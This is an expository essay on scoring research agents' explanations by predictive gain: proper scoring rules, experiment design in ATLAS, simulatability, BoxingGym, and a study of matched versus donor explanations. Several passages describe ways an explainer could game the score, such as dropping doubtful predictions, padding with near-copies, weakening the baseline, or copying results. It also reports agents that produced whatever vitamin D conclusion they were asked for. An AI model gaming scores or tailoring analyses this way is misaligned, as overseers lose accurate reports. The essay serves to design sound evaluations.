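A scorer usually knows little about how a research agent arrived at its explanation. An explanation in words has no parameter count, and a reader often can't tell which clauses the agent added to cover an awkward result. This makes the philosophical dispute over predictivism less pressing. Many critics of predictivism accept, or at least leave open, that a successful prediction can be a sign of something else that is good about a theory. That is reason enough for a scorer to prefer held-out outcomes, results that neither the explainer nor the forecaster has seen, because the explainer can't have fitted its explanation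 to them.

A run of successes can also tell us about whoever produced it. The philosopher Patrick Maher compares two people. One watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts the hundredth. The other predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. We trust the second person's hundredth prediction far more, because that person is much more likely to have a reliable method we don't know about than to have guessed 99 tosses correctly by luck. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, replies that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. Even so, the example suggests keeping a record of each explainer's predictions across many explanations.

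This scoring works only if the explainer has not seen the outcomes. *State of the field* describes a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted her data, and suggests that the deception casts doubt on her results as well as her honesty. Anyone who has announced a prediction also has a motive to make the data match it, so some philosophers put more trust in accommodated data, which the explanation was built to fit. This is another reason to have someone other than the explainer run the experiments that test the predictions.

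### The gain in bits

How much a correct prediction should earn depends on how likely the result was without the explanation. For the outcome that actually occurred, let p₀ be the probability that the baseline forecast gave it and p₁ the probability that the forecast with the explanation gave it. Then

gain in bits = log2(p₁ ÷ p₀)

An explanation gains one bit if it doubles the probability of what happened and loses one bit if it halves that probability.

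Suppose that removing a part of a method makes the results worse 90% of the time, and that the baseline forecaster knows this. Explanation A implies a 95% chance that removing one particular part will make the results worse. Explanation B implies that this part does almost nothing, and that the chance is 20%.

| Forecast | Chance that the ablation hurts | Gain if it hurts | Gain if it is harmless |
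|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 95% | +0.08 bits | −1.00 bit |
| Explanation B | 20% | −2.17 bits | +3.00 bits |

A's prediction is safe and earns very little when it comes true. A would need 39 successes in a row to match what B can earn from one, and a single failure would cancel almost 13 of them. Even if A had predicted harm with certainty, it would have earned only log2(1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.15 bits. An explanation that merely repeats the 90% earns nothing whatever the result. Popper reached the same conclusion about Adler's theory.

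Safe predictions accumulate credit slowly. If the true chance of harm is 95%, A earns an average of 0.024 bits per test. If it is 90%, A adds nothing true and loses an average of 0.030 bits per test. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take well over a hundred ablations. B gains an average of 1.97 bits per test if its 20% is correct and loses 1.65 if the usual 90% applies, so a handful of tests would be enough to tell which rate is right. B's prediction is also the more severe test in Mayo's sense. At the default rate, a false explanation passes nine times in ten if it predicts harm, but only once in ten if it predicts no harm.

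B comes out ahead only if the ablation is harmless more than 42% of the time, so explainers should predict the opposite of the default only when they have good reason to. Safe predictions are also worth testing now and then because an explanation can lose a lot of credit if one fails, even though passing earns little.

All these figures depend on the baseline. If the baseline forecaster did not account for the fact that ablations usually hurt and gave 50%, A would earn 0.93 bits for the same correct prediction, nearly twelve times as much. The explanation would receive credit for a fact about ablations in general. The baseline forecaster should therefore account for the relevant base rates.

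### Proper scoring rules

The gain is the difference between two logarithmic scores. A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero. The Brier score is the squared error of the probability:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the ablation hurts, A's Brier score is 0.0025, the baseline's is 0.01 and B's is 0.64. If the ablation is harmless, the scores are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.04, in the same order.

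Many useful predictions concern the size of an effect, which neither of these formulas covers as it stands. For those, a forecaster can give a lower limit l and an upper limit u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, with an equal chance of missing on each side:

interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

Again, lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that an ablation will reduce accuracy by between 2 and 6 points. Then α is 0.2, and each point outside the interval adds 10 to the score. If accuracy falls by 5 points, the score is 4, the width of the interval. If it falls by 8, the score is 4 + 10 × 2 = 24. A cautious forecaster who gives an interval from 0 to 20 will probably never miss, but will score 20 every time.

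All three are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they actually believe. This is easy to check for the Brier score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the average score it expects is

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The logarithmic score has the same property. If a forecaster believes that an ablation has a 20% chance of hurting, its expected score is −0.72 bits for reporting 20%, −1 bit for hedging at 50%, and −1.34 bits for exaggerating to 1%. Counting correct predictions is not proper in this sense, because a forecaster who is 60% sure gets the same credit for claiming to be certain.

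Vague wording, which Popper calls the soothsayer's trick, also stops being useful under a proper scoring rule. Someone has to turn "may be less effective on some tasks" into a probability, and a claim that vague will leave the probability near the baseline, where it earns almost no credit. Subtracting the baseline's score doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, provided the forecaster can't influence the baseline. A forecaster that supplied both probabilities could increase its credit by making the baseline worse.

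The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose an explanation had put the chance of harm at 99.9% and the ablation turned out to be harmless. Its logarithmic loss relative to the baseline would be 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for A, while its Brier score would be 0.998, close to A's 0.90. Under the logarithmic rule, one overconfident forecast can outweigh dozens of good ones, and giving zero probability to something that happens produces an infinite loss. A scorer can avoid this by limiting forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%, but the rule is then no longer strictly proper at the extremes.

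### Choosing what to predict

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on each question, but it doesn't determine which questions the explainer answers. If the score is an average of raw Brier or logarithmic scores, the explainer does best by choosing questions with obvious answers. Measuring the gain over a baseline removes that incentive, because obvious questions then earn no credit, but the explainer can still raise its score by selecting questions in other ways.

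If the reward is the average gain, the explainer should submit only the prediction on which it expects to gain most. Suppose an explanation has ten testable consequences and the explainer privately doubts four. It can leave those four out without misreporting any probability, but the score will then overstate how well the whole explanation holds up. The failure condition is an obvious thing to leave out.

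Rewarding the total gain gives the explainer a reason to submit every prediction that differs from the baseline's. That is better, but it also encourages padding. An explainer that is right about A's 95% could submit a hundred near-copies of the same ablation, with slightly different datasets or random seeds, and expect 2.4 bits in total. That is more than B expects from its one test, even though the copies all test the same claim.

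One remedy is to have someone else set the questions and to score every unanswered question as a baseline forecast, which gains zero. Another is to have the explainer list all the consequences it can find and then draw the tests from that list at random. This stops the explainer from dropping a prediction later, but not from leaving one off the list. Whoever sets the questions also needs a way to decide which experiments are worth running.

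### Tests on which explanations disagree

An experiment can separate two explanations only to the extent that they disagree about its outcome, and we can calculate how much they disagree before running it. In the ablation example, if the part turns out to be harmless, B gains 3 bits and A loses 1, so the result favours B by 4 bits. This difference is log2(0.80 ÷ 0.05), which doesn't depend on the baseline. If both explanations had given the same probability, the difference would have been zero whatever happened.

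Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, automated this way of choosing experiments. They worked on a problem from cognitive science, where researchers watch the choices an animal or person makes to try to discover how it learns from rewards. They used a simulated learner instead, whose rules they knew, so that they could check the answer. In each experiment the learner chose repeatedly between options, and the experimenter decided in advance which options would give a reward at each step.

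The system works in cycles, starting with data from two random experiments. It trains many small neural networks to reproduce the learner's choices. Training penalizes every internal variable and connection a network uses, so a researcher can see which quantities each network tracks and what affects what. Varying the penalty produces both simple and complicated hypotheses. The system selects a few that do reasonably well at predicting data they were not trained on. It then searches for the experiment where their predictions differ most, runs it on the learner, adds the result to the data and trains a new set of networks.

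To measure disagreement, the system has each network simulate the experiment and calculates how probable the other networks find the simulated behaviour. Let ℓ(i, j) be the average log-probability that model j gives to behaviour generated by model i. Then

disagreement = average of [ℓ(i, i) − ℓ(i, j)] over all pairs of different models

The value is high when each model assigns high probability to its own behaviour and low probability to the behaviour of the others. To find a good experiment, the system starts with a random schedule of rewards, switches one reward on or off at a time, and keeps each change that increases disagreement between the models. The search stops when no single change helps. The system runs this search from 128 starting points and keeps the best schedule.

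By the same calculation, our two explanations disagree by 2.34 bits on the ablation where A gives 95% and B gives 20%. On another ablation, where A gives 95% and B gives 90%, they disagree by 0.027 bits. We can expect to learn almost ninety times as much about which explanation is right from the first experiment, and it may cost no more to run.

In a first demonstration, Éltető and colleagues used the system to distinguish two learners that differed only in how fast they updated their estimates. The best schedule rewarded one option, then both, then the other, then both again, and finally the first. The switches came when the two learners' behaviour had become similar, and each switch made it diverge again. All ten independent searches also left out one reward in the middle of a block, an omission that looked like a mistake.

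In the main test, ATLAS had to recover the structure of two kinds of learner. One keeps an estimate of the value of each option. The other, called an actor-critic, keeps its preferences between options separate from its estimate of how well things are going overall. After 100 experiments, ATLAS had found the correct structure in all eight runs for both learners. It took 1,000 random experiments to match this result. Researchers commonly use experiments in which the chances of reward drift gradually. It also took 1,000 of these to match the result for the first learner, and they never matched it for the second. For predicting choices in a separate set of hand-designed experiments, 100 experiments from ATLAS were nearly as good as 1,000 random ones.

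Both learners were simulated, and earlier work had already used them to test this type of network. Disagreement among candidates is less useful if they are all wrong in the same way, because the system then keeps running experiments that separate bad models from one another. Éltető and colleagues cite studies in which random experiments did better than chosen ones for this reason. A scorer can reduce the risk by including the baseline forecast among the rivals and choosing some experiments at random.

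Explanations in words don't produce probabilities, so a forecaster has to read each rival explanation and estimate the outcome of each candidate experiment under it. This takes little compute compared with training a model, but a misreading could make two explanations seem to disagree when they don't. The rivals also have to be plausible. An explainer that supplied its own rivals could choose weak ones and win easily. ATLAS instead favours candidates that already predict the existing data fairly well.

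### Interventions and further samples

Agents make it easy to reanalyse existing data repeatedly, which can look like testing. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) contrasts this with programming. When an agent writes software, each run can show that the program is wrong, so repeated attempts rule out bad versions. But when it analyses a fixed dataset, it can keep changing the statistical model until it finds a publishable pattern, without any new measurement that could contradict it.

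Researchers gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018 and told both to make only defensible choices. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. The first reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported practically no effect (p = 0.855).

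The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its estimate per nanomole. In the first agent's units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the first one's effect. Still, each agent produced the conclusion it had been asked for, and a reader who saw only one analysis would not have known that the other was possible.

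Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from such an analysis should come with a serious attempt to refute it. The agent should suggest alternative explanations and run the checks most likely to overturn its own conclusion. Researchers used to skip this because it took time, but if an analysis now takes almost no effort, neither does an attempt to refute it. Fa and Culjak point to a 2025 system called POPPER, in which agents design a series of tests to try to falsify a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. POPPER works only on existing databases, though, and they argue that agents should also design new experiments that can separate competing explanations.

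Explanations that give a result the same probability earn equal credit for it, so more data of the same kind may not show which is right. Suppose one explanation of Overlap Density attributes its gain to more accurate labels and another to moderately uncertain examples, but in the available data the ranking favours examples that are both accurately labelled and moderately uncertain. Each explanation then implies that the method will work on a fresh sample from the same source. If the probability of success is 95% under both, the result favours neither, and testing a hundred more samples wouldn't change that. Likewise, further events at ten metres would have kept confirming the false account of muons and electrons.

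An intervention, a deliberate change to one factor of a system, can separate factors that normally occur together. For example, a researcher could build two training sets with equally uncertain examples but different proportions of correct labels. If one explanation gives a 90% chance that the set with more accurate labels will produce the larger gain, and another gives 10%, a single result favours one explanation by log2(9), or about 3.2 bits. Fa and Culjak make the same point using the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. Causal conclusions rest on assumptions about how the data arose, which the correlations in those data can't test. Whether an account that predicts interventions also counts as an explanation is a separate question.

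An intervention can fail to distinguish between explanations. The random experiments that ATLAS outperformed were interventions, since the experimenter set every reward, but they took up to ten times as many trials because most did little to separate the candidate models. An intervention can also change more than its designer intended. For example, selecting for accurate labels might also make the examples easier, and then a larger gain would again have two possible causes.

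Machine-learning agents can usually run the intervention themselves, which puts them in a better position than the data analysts that Fa and Culjak describe. Further samples are still useful for measuring noise. If repeating the training run with new random seeds changes the result as much as the intervention did, the result favours neither explanation.

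## Scoring an explanation by how much it helps someone else predict

The gain in bits compares a forecast made with the explanation to one made without it. If the explainer makes both forecasts, the comparison mostly measures the explainer's knowledge rather than the quality of the explanation. An agent that has run fifty experiments on a method knows roughly how it behaves, and may forecast the fifty-first well even if its written explanation is wrong. Researchers therefore score the text by how much it improves the predictions of a forecaster who has not seen the experiments, so anything the explainer knows but didn't write down doesn't raise the score.

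### Predicting what a model will answer

Scoring an explanation by how much it helps someone else predict comes from research on explaining AI models. A model answers a question and gives a reason for its answer, and an observer uses the reason to work out the answer. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour after reading an explanation of it.

An observer can also guess correctly even when the explanation is poor. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for two ways this can happen. The answer may be obvious from the question, so they subtracted the observer's accuracy on the question alone. The explanation may also give the answer away, which they call leakage. They counted an explanation as leaking if the observer got the answer right from the explanation without seeing the question. For example, one question asked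 what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. The explanation was that they are likely to be exhausted, and one of the three options was "exhaustion".

Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, since a good reason often points straight to the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Discarding leaking explanations would have left them with very little data, so they calculated the gain separately for the two groups and gave each group equal weight:

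gain = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for the others)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other ten lower it from 60% to 50%. The plain average gain is 30.5 points, but the adjusted score is only 12.5 because it weights the two groups equally. One drawback of the adjustment is that half of the score depends on a handful of examples when nearly all the explanations leak. Another is that the other half still comes from explanations that may only repeat the answer.

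In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) dealt with leakage by having people predict a model's answers to related questions instead of the one it had explained. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Repeating the answer about eagles doesn't help the reader predict the answer about penguins, so the explanation has to contain something more general. For each explanation, a language model wrote up to ten related questions. People then inferred how the explained model would answer each one, or marked it as not settled by the explanation. Precision is the share of settled questions on which the model answered as they expected.

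The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues consider low. For example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. That explanation is sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and when asked, GPT-4 said it wasn't. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, which is a reason not to replace a prediction test with readers' approval. To check that their measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

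People are slow and expensive forecasters, so most later studies use a language model instead. Chen and colleagues' data give some support for this, since GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the choice of forecaster affects the score. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how much the same explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker and a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for the weaker forecaster and 0.15 for the stronger one, which had less to gain because it already predicted the answers fairly well. Predictive gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the forecaster, and we can compare two explanations' scores only if the same forecaster read both.

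A further experiment by the same researchers shows why a gain over the description may not be enough. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a forecaster predict how a model would answer a second question about a passage, after seeing how it had answered the first. Step-by-step reasoning written by a Llama 3 model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers, and the rest from information about Llama. A score meant to credit an explanation of one particular thing needs a control in which the forecaster reads an explanation of something else.

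### Explaining single neurons

Researchers have used the same test on individual neurons in a language model. A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations in a passage. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the score as the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

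Because no step needs a person, OpenAI could publish explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more capable explainers wrote explanations that scored higher, although people still did better than GPT-4. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's responses to them.

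In a simpler version that is now common, the forecaster only has to say whether the neuron will be active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of unseen passages that the forecaster classifies correctly. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from the passages that activated them most. Using only those descriptions, it then classified 20 more passages per neuron, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for a network designed to have few active neurons, and 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width.

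An explanation can score well this way even if the network it describes has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with copies whose weights they had randomized. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In many settings, explanations of the random networks' features scored about as well as those of the trained networks' features.

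Those explanations may well have been accurate. A feature in a random network can respond reliably to a particular word, and a forecaster who knows the word can predict when the feature will be active. But the network never learned to use that feature, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation has found part of how a trained model works. Heap and colleagues recommend always scoring a randomised network as well. A similar check for research agents would be to ask them to explain why one training run beat another when the two differed only in their random seeds. If these explanations scored as well as explanations of real improvements, the score would be measuring something other than insight into the method.

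### Ten simulated worlds

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to scientific discovery. It uses ten simulated worlds based on existing scientific models, including the growth of sea cows, the spread of an infection and people's choices between money now and more money later. One language model, the scientist, runs ten experiments in a world, choosing each after seeing the results of the last. It then writes an explanation for a second model, the novice, which has to predict outcomes without running any experiments. The explanation has a length limit because Gandhi and colleagues think a good theory should be short as well as predictive.

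To compare worlds with different units, they standardised the errors:

standardised error = (model's error − error of always predicting the average) ÷ spread of outcomes

A score of zero means the predictions were as good as always guessing the average outcome, and lower is better. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as both scientist and novice, when the prompt included a description of what the world represented. Since the same model plays both roles, the scientist's error before any experiments is a rough baseline for the novice's error.

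| World and what to predict | Scientist, no experiments | Scientist, ten experiments | Novice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons: population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Infection: number infected | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Predators and prey: populations | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Gambling: a player's emotions | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Sea cows: length | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| School test: correct answers | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
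| Moral dilemmas: whom to save | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Money now or later: choice | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Breast cancer surgery: survival | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Hidden sources: signal strength | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |

The explanation made predictions better than the baseline in five worlds, made no difference in one and made them worse in four. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the improvement is clear only for the falcons, the infection, and the predators and prey. The 4.75 for the hidden sources has an uncertainty of 4.51, so it shows little except that some explanations there were very misleading.

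The middle column helps locate the failures. In the surgery world, the scientist's own predictions got worse as it gathered data, so it had little worth passing on. The same happened with money now or later, where Gandhi and colleagues think the model read too much into a few observations. In the school test, the scientist learned something useful, but the novice did not improve. For predators and prey, the novice improved roughly half as much as the scientist.

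The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better on both halves of the task. But the researchers had written the rules of every world and knew that a short explanation existed. A research agent working on a real training method has no guarantee that one exists.

### Matched and donor explanations

Ning and colleagues adapted the design to machine-learning experiments and added the control that Hong and Roth's result calls for. Their forecaster predicts how a planned change will affect a model's performance. It sees either a description alone (the model's current results and the planned change) or the description with the agent's explanation of that change, called the matched explanation. In a third context, it gets a donor explanation, which an agent wrote for a different case. This gives two gains:

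gain over description = error with description alone − error with matched explanation

gain over donor = error with donor explanation − error with matched explanation

An explanation could achieve the first gain by giving advice that helps with many experiments, but it achieves the second only if it fits its own case better than the donor's explanation does.

Agents seldom write testable explanations, so Ning and colleagues also designed a card with six fields. The agent has to state the direction of the effect, its size, an intermediate measurement that should change, the conditions in which the change should help, a result that would refute the explanation, and what should happen under a different change. When agents proposed changes in the ordinary way, none of 60 proposals covered all six points, compared with 59 of 60 when they used the card. In another setting, where agents wrote free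 text and a program extracted the six points, asking agents to cover them raised the number of complete cards only from 1 to 20 out of 144.

The main experiments covered 336 cases in three settings:

- The 120 artificial cases used small learning problems that the researchers had made themselves.
- The 72 Tox21 cases involved predicting whether chemicals are active in 12 laboratory tests related to toxicity. Typical changes were a more detailed encoding of each molecule or a stronger penalty on large weights.
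- The 144 OpenML cases used 24 public datasets of tabular data, such as house prices and credit approvals, with changes such as training for more rounds.

The researchers recorded all the explanations and forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. The forecaster, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made two separate forecasts of each case in each context. Model calls cost less than $20 in total for all three settings, so forecasting adds little to the cost of the experiments.

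The table shows the forecaster's average error. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random active chemical above a random inactive one. Skill measures how much better a model's predictions are than trivial ones.

| Predicted outcome | Description only | Matched explanation | Donor explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cases: change in accuracy (points) | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Tox21: change in ROC AUC | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
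| OpenML: change in skill | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.084 |

None of the differences between matched explanations and descriptions is large enough to rule out chance. The result closest to a success came from the artificial cases, where the forecaster also predicted the change in log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes. For that prediction, matched explanations beat donor explanations by 0.051 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.108) and the description by 0.036, with an interval that just included zero.

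Explanations also made the forecaster less certain without much improving its calibration. In the artificial cases, its 80% intervals for accuracy widened from 4.6 to 9.4 points, but the share that contained the outcome rose only from 59% to 61%. The interval score, which penalises unnecessary width, got worse.

One possible reason for these results is that the agents' cards for the artificial cases almost always gave the direction as "improvement", which doesn't help a forecaster work out which changes will succeed. In 30 cases, the researchers also ran the follow-up experiment that the agent had named in advance, to see whether the effect became weaker, stronger, reversed or stayed the same. The agents were right 11 times and never answered "same", although always giving that answer would have been right just as often.

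### Agreement without accuracy

The cards' one large effect was to make repeated forecasts more consistent. On Tox21, the forecaster's two forecasts of the same case differed by 0.0100 on average when it saw only the description and by 0.0036 when it had the matched card, a 64.5% reduction. Donor cards reduced the difference by 59.1%, even though they described a different case. Neither kind of card noticeably reduced the error.

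The likely cause is the numbers in the cards. Two forecasters who read that a change should add about 0.01 will both answer something near 0.01, whether or not that is right. Ning and colleagues tested this afterwards with a second forecaster, DeepSeek V4 Flash, by splitting each card into its numerical predictions and its account of the mechanism. The numbers alone reduced the average disagreement from 0.0043 to 0.0025, while the mechanism alone reduced it only to 0.0038. Forecasts made with any version of the card were slightly less accurate than forecasts made from the description.

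Agreement between forecasters is easy to measure without running the experiments, but high agreement does not necessarily mean that an explanation is clear or informative. On Tox21, agreement would have been high for explanations that did not improve accuracy, including explanations of the wrong case.

### A note that did help

To test whether the forecaster could use a good explanation at all, Ning and colleagues wrote true and false explanatory notes themselves. They made 20 pairs of artificial tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differed only in whether the labels depended linearly on the inputs. The planned change was to give the model squares and products of the inputs as extra features, which on average raised accuracy by 11.4 points in the nonlinear tasks and lowered it by 1.1 points in the linear ones. The description didn't reveal whether the task was linear. The true note did,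 without giving any results, and the false note described the other task in the pair.

The average error was 6.39 points with the description, 3.80 with the true note and 8.15 with the false note. A forecaster who knew both average effects but not which kind of task it had could reasonably predict 5.2 points every time and would be wrong by about 6.3, which is close to the error with the description. The true note gave the kind of task, and the forecaster worked out much of what followed from it.

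The forecaster's repeated forecasts differed more from one another when it had the true note than when it had the description (1.28 against 0.77 points), even though the note improved accuracy. On Tox21, the cards had increased agreement without improving accuracy.

The false note also shows that the gain over the donor can overstate how much an explanation helps. The true note beat the false note by 4.36 points, but it beat the description by only 2.60. The other 1.76 points came from the harm the false note did. A useless matched explanation could therefore still beat a donor that misled the forecaster. An explanation should get credit only if it beats both the donor and the description.

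### What a null result can mean

An explanation might bring no measurable gain even if it has value. The studies above suggest several reasons why, and the OpenML results contain examples of most of them.

The program that turned the agents' notes into cards returned nothing usable in 78 of the 144 OpenML cases, so the forecaster often got a card with blank fields instead of an explanation. Ning and colleagues later gave the complete notes to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its error was 0.0831 with the matched notes and 0.0826 with the description, so blank cards weren't the whole problem. The notes may have contained only what the forecaster already knew.

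The forecaster may also be too weak to use what it reads. On OpenML, its forecasts from the description had an average error of 0.0837, while predicting no change would have given 0.0834. One dataset of Brazilian house prices caused more than a third of the error, and without it the forecaster did slightly better than predicting no change (0.055 against 0.059). A forecaster that gets so little from the current results and the planned change may not get much from a mechanism either. The true notes show that such a model can reason from an explanation when few steps link it to the result and the effect is large, but the changes on Tox21 and OpenML were smaller and harder to derive.

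A third possibility is that the donor was too similar. On Tox21 and OpenML, the donor explanation came from a case with the same dataset, amount of training data and planned change, and only the random seed differed. The change had an effect in the same direction for both seeds in 27 of 36 Tox21 pairs and 54 of 72 OpenML pairs. Giving the forecaster the measured result for the other seed halved its error on OpenML, from 0.092 to 0.046. A correct explanation of one case would therefore be largely correct for the other, so a tie between the two explanations doesn't show that they were generic.

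One Tox21 pair shows what the donor control can detect when the explanations differ. The planned change was to describe each molecule by larger fragments. The matched card predicted that ROC AUC would fall by 0.010 because different fragments would get the same code. The donor card predicted a rise of 0.012 because larger fragments would capture more of the ring structure. ROC AUC fell by 0.020. The forecaster had predicted a change of −0.003 from the description, −0.013 with the matched card and +0.001 with the donor card. Ning and colleagues picked this example before they knew the outcome, but it is only one case. ROC AUC also fell in the donor's own case, so the donor card was wrong in both.

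Finally, the gain may be real but too small to detect. On Tox21, the 95% interval for the gain over the description runs from about −0.003 to +0.003. Since the average error was 0.0206, the data are consistent with an improvement of up to 15%. There may also be little for an explanation to predict. The two seeds in a Tox21 pair typically differed by 0.014 in their outcomes, and explaining why larger fragments help or hurt doesn't help much in predicting a difference caused by the seed.

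Controls can narrow down these possibilities, but they must use the same tasks as the explanations. Ning and colleagues tested their true notes only on artificial tasks. If an expert's note on a Tox21 change had also failed to help, we would suspect the forecaster or the task. If it had helped, we would blame the agents' explanations.

### Copied answers and length limits

When an explanation improves someone's predictions, the gain may come from answers written into its text. This is one way a prediction score can reward curve fitting. Leakage tests and length limits are meant to prevent this, but each works only under certain conditions.

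Hase and colleagues test for leakage by showing the observer the explanation without the question. This works when each explanation belongs to one question, but an explanation of a training method has to serve for many experiments. If it listed twenty ablation results, it would leak all twenty answers, but the test would miss the leak because a forecaster who wasn't told which ablation to predict couldn't pick the right result. Asking about new cases, as Chen and colleagues did, is safer because the explainer can't copy results that don't exist yet. The forecaster could still interpolate between the results that the explainer lists.

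A length limit makes it harder to just list the results, but only when the list would exceed the limit. In BoxingGym, ordinary models could write up to 512 tokens, which is easily enough for ten results. One published explanation of the school test mostly lists nine separate results, such as which students got question 1 right, and adds little beyond the remark that some questions seem easier than others. With hundreds of results, the scientist would have had to find a pattern to stay within the same limit.

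The pattern can still be a fitted curve. In another version of BoxingGym, the scientist also writes a statistical model and fits it to the data. Its explanation of the school test gives ability scores for students and difficulty scores for questions, for example 0.544 for student 2 and −0.873 for question 1. With six students and six questions, these twelve numbers are enough to predict all 36 answers. They are much shorter than a full list of the answers, but they don't help predict a seventh student's. The general part of the explanation, that able students get more answers right and hard questions are answered correctly less often, would still apply to new students. Testing the explanation on a new class could separate the contribution of this general part from that of the scores, which testing it on the original six students can't do.

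A very tight length limit may make things worse, because an answer is usually shorter than the reason for it. The numerical target on one of Ning and colleagues' cards takes up a few characters, while the account of the mechanism needs several sentences. An explainer that has to cut something will keep whatever helps the forecaster most, which will be the number if it is reliable. Even if the explainer forecast that number honestly before anyone knew the result, the score would then reward its skill at forecasting, and the explanation would get credit for the number's accuracy.

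The most direct remedy is to score the text again after removing every sentence that states the outcome. When Ning and colleagues split the Tox21 cards, they deleted sentences that forecast the target measure and kept those about the process and earlier public measurements. The forecaster's error was 0.0182 with the numbers alone and 0.0182 with the mechanism alone, compared with 0.0174 for the description, so there was no gain to attribute to either part. If a future explanation does bring a gain, and the gain remains after this deletion on cases unlike those the explainer studied, the forecaster can't have got it by copying.

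## Forecasting experiments without explaining them

A forecaster who has seen enough similar experiments can predict the next one even when the explanation being scored is wrong or empty, much as a model can predict a planet's orbit without learning the law of gravity. The better models already forecast experiments without an explanation, the less reliable a prediction score is as a measure of the explanation. Models now forecast machine-learning experiments fairly well if they have records of similar ones.

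### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea that appeared after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1.

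GPT-4.1 chose the winner in 51.9% of pairs. After the researchers trained it further on 6,000 older pairs, each labelled only with the winner, it reached 77%. On 45 pairs from language processing, the trained model was right 64.4% of the time, while a majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of seven pairs. The trained model also scored 63.6% on 35 projects whose results had never been online.

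A less prominent result that matters more for scoring explanations came from training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before it answered. The researchers had no expert reasoning to train on, so they had GPT-4.1 produce several arguments for each pair and kept only those that ended in the right answer. Accuracy after this training was 48%. They suspect that many of the arguments were unsound, which is plausible because a model that starts near chance gets many answers right by luck. Selecting reasons by whether they led to a correct prediction did not select good reasons, and the best forecaster in the study gave no reasons.

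The model might instead have relied on a shortcut. New methods usually win in the papers that propose them, so a model could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen, Si and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea made little difference. These tests rule out the crudest shortcuts but not subtler ones. GPT-3.5, an older model, reached only 53.7% accuracy after the same training, which suggests that the task takes broad knowledge of the field rather than just a shortcut.

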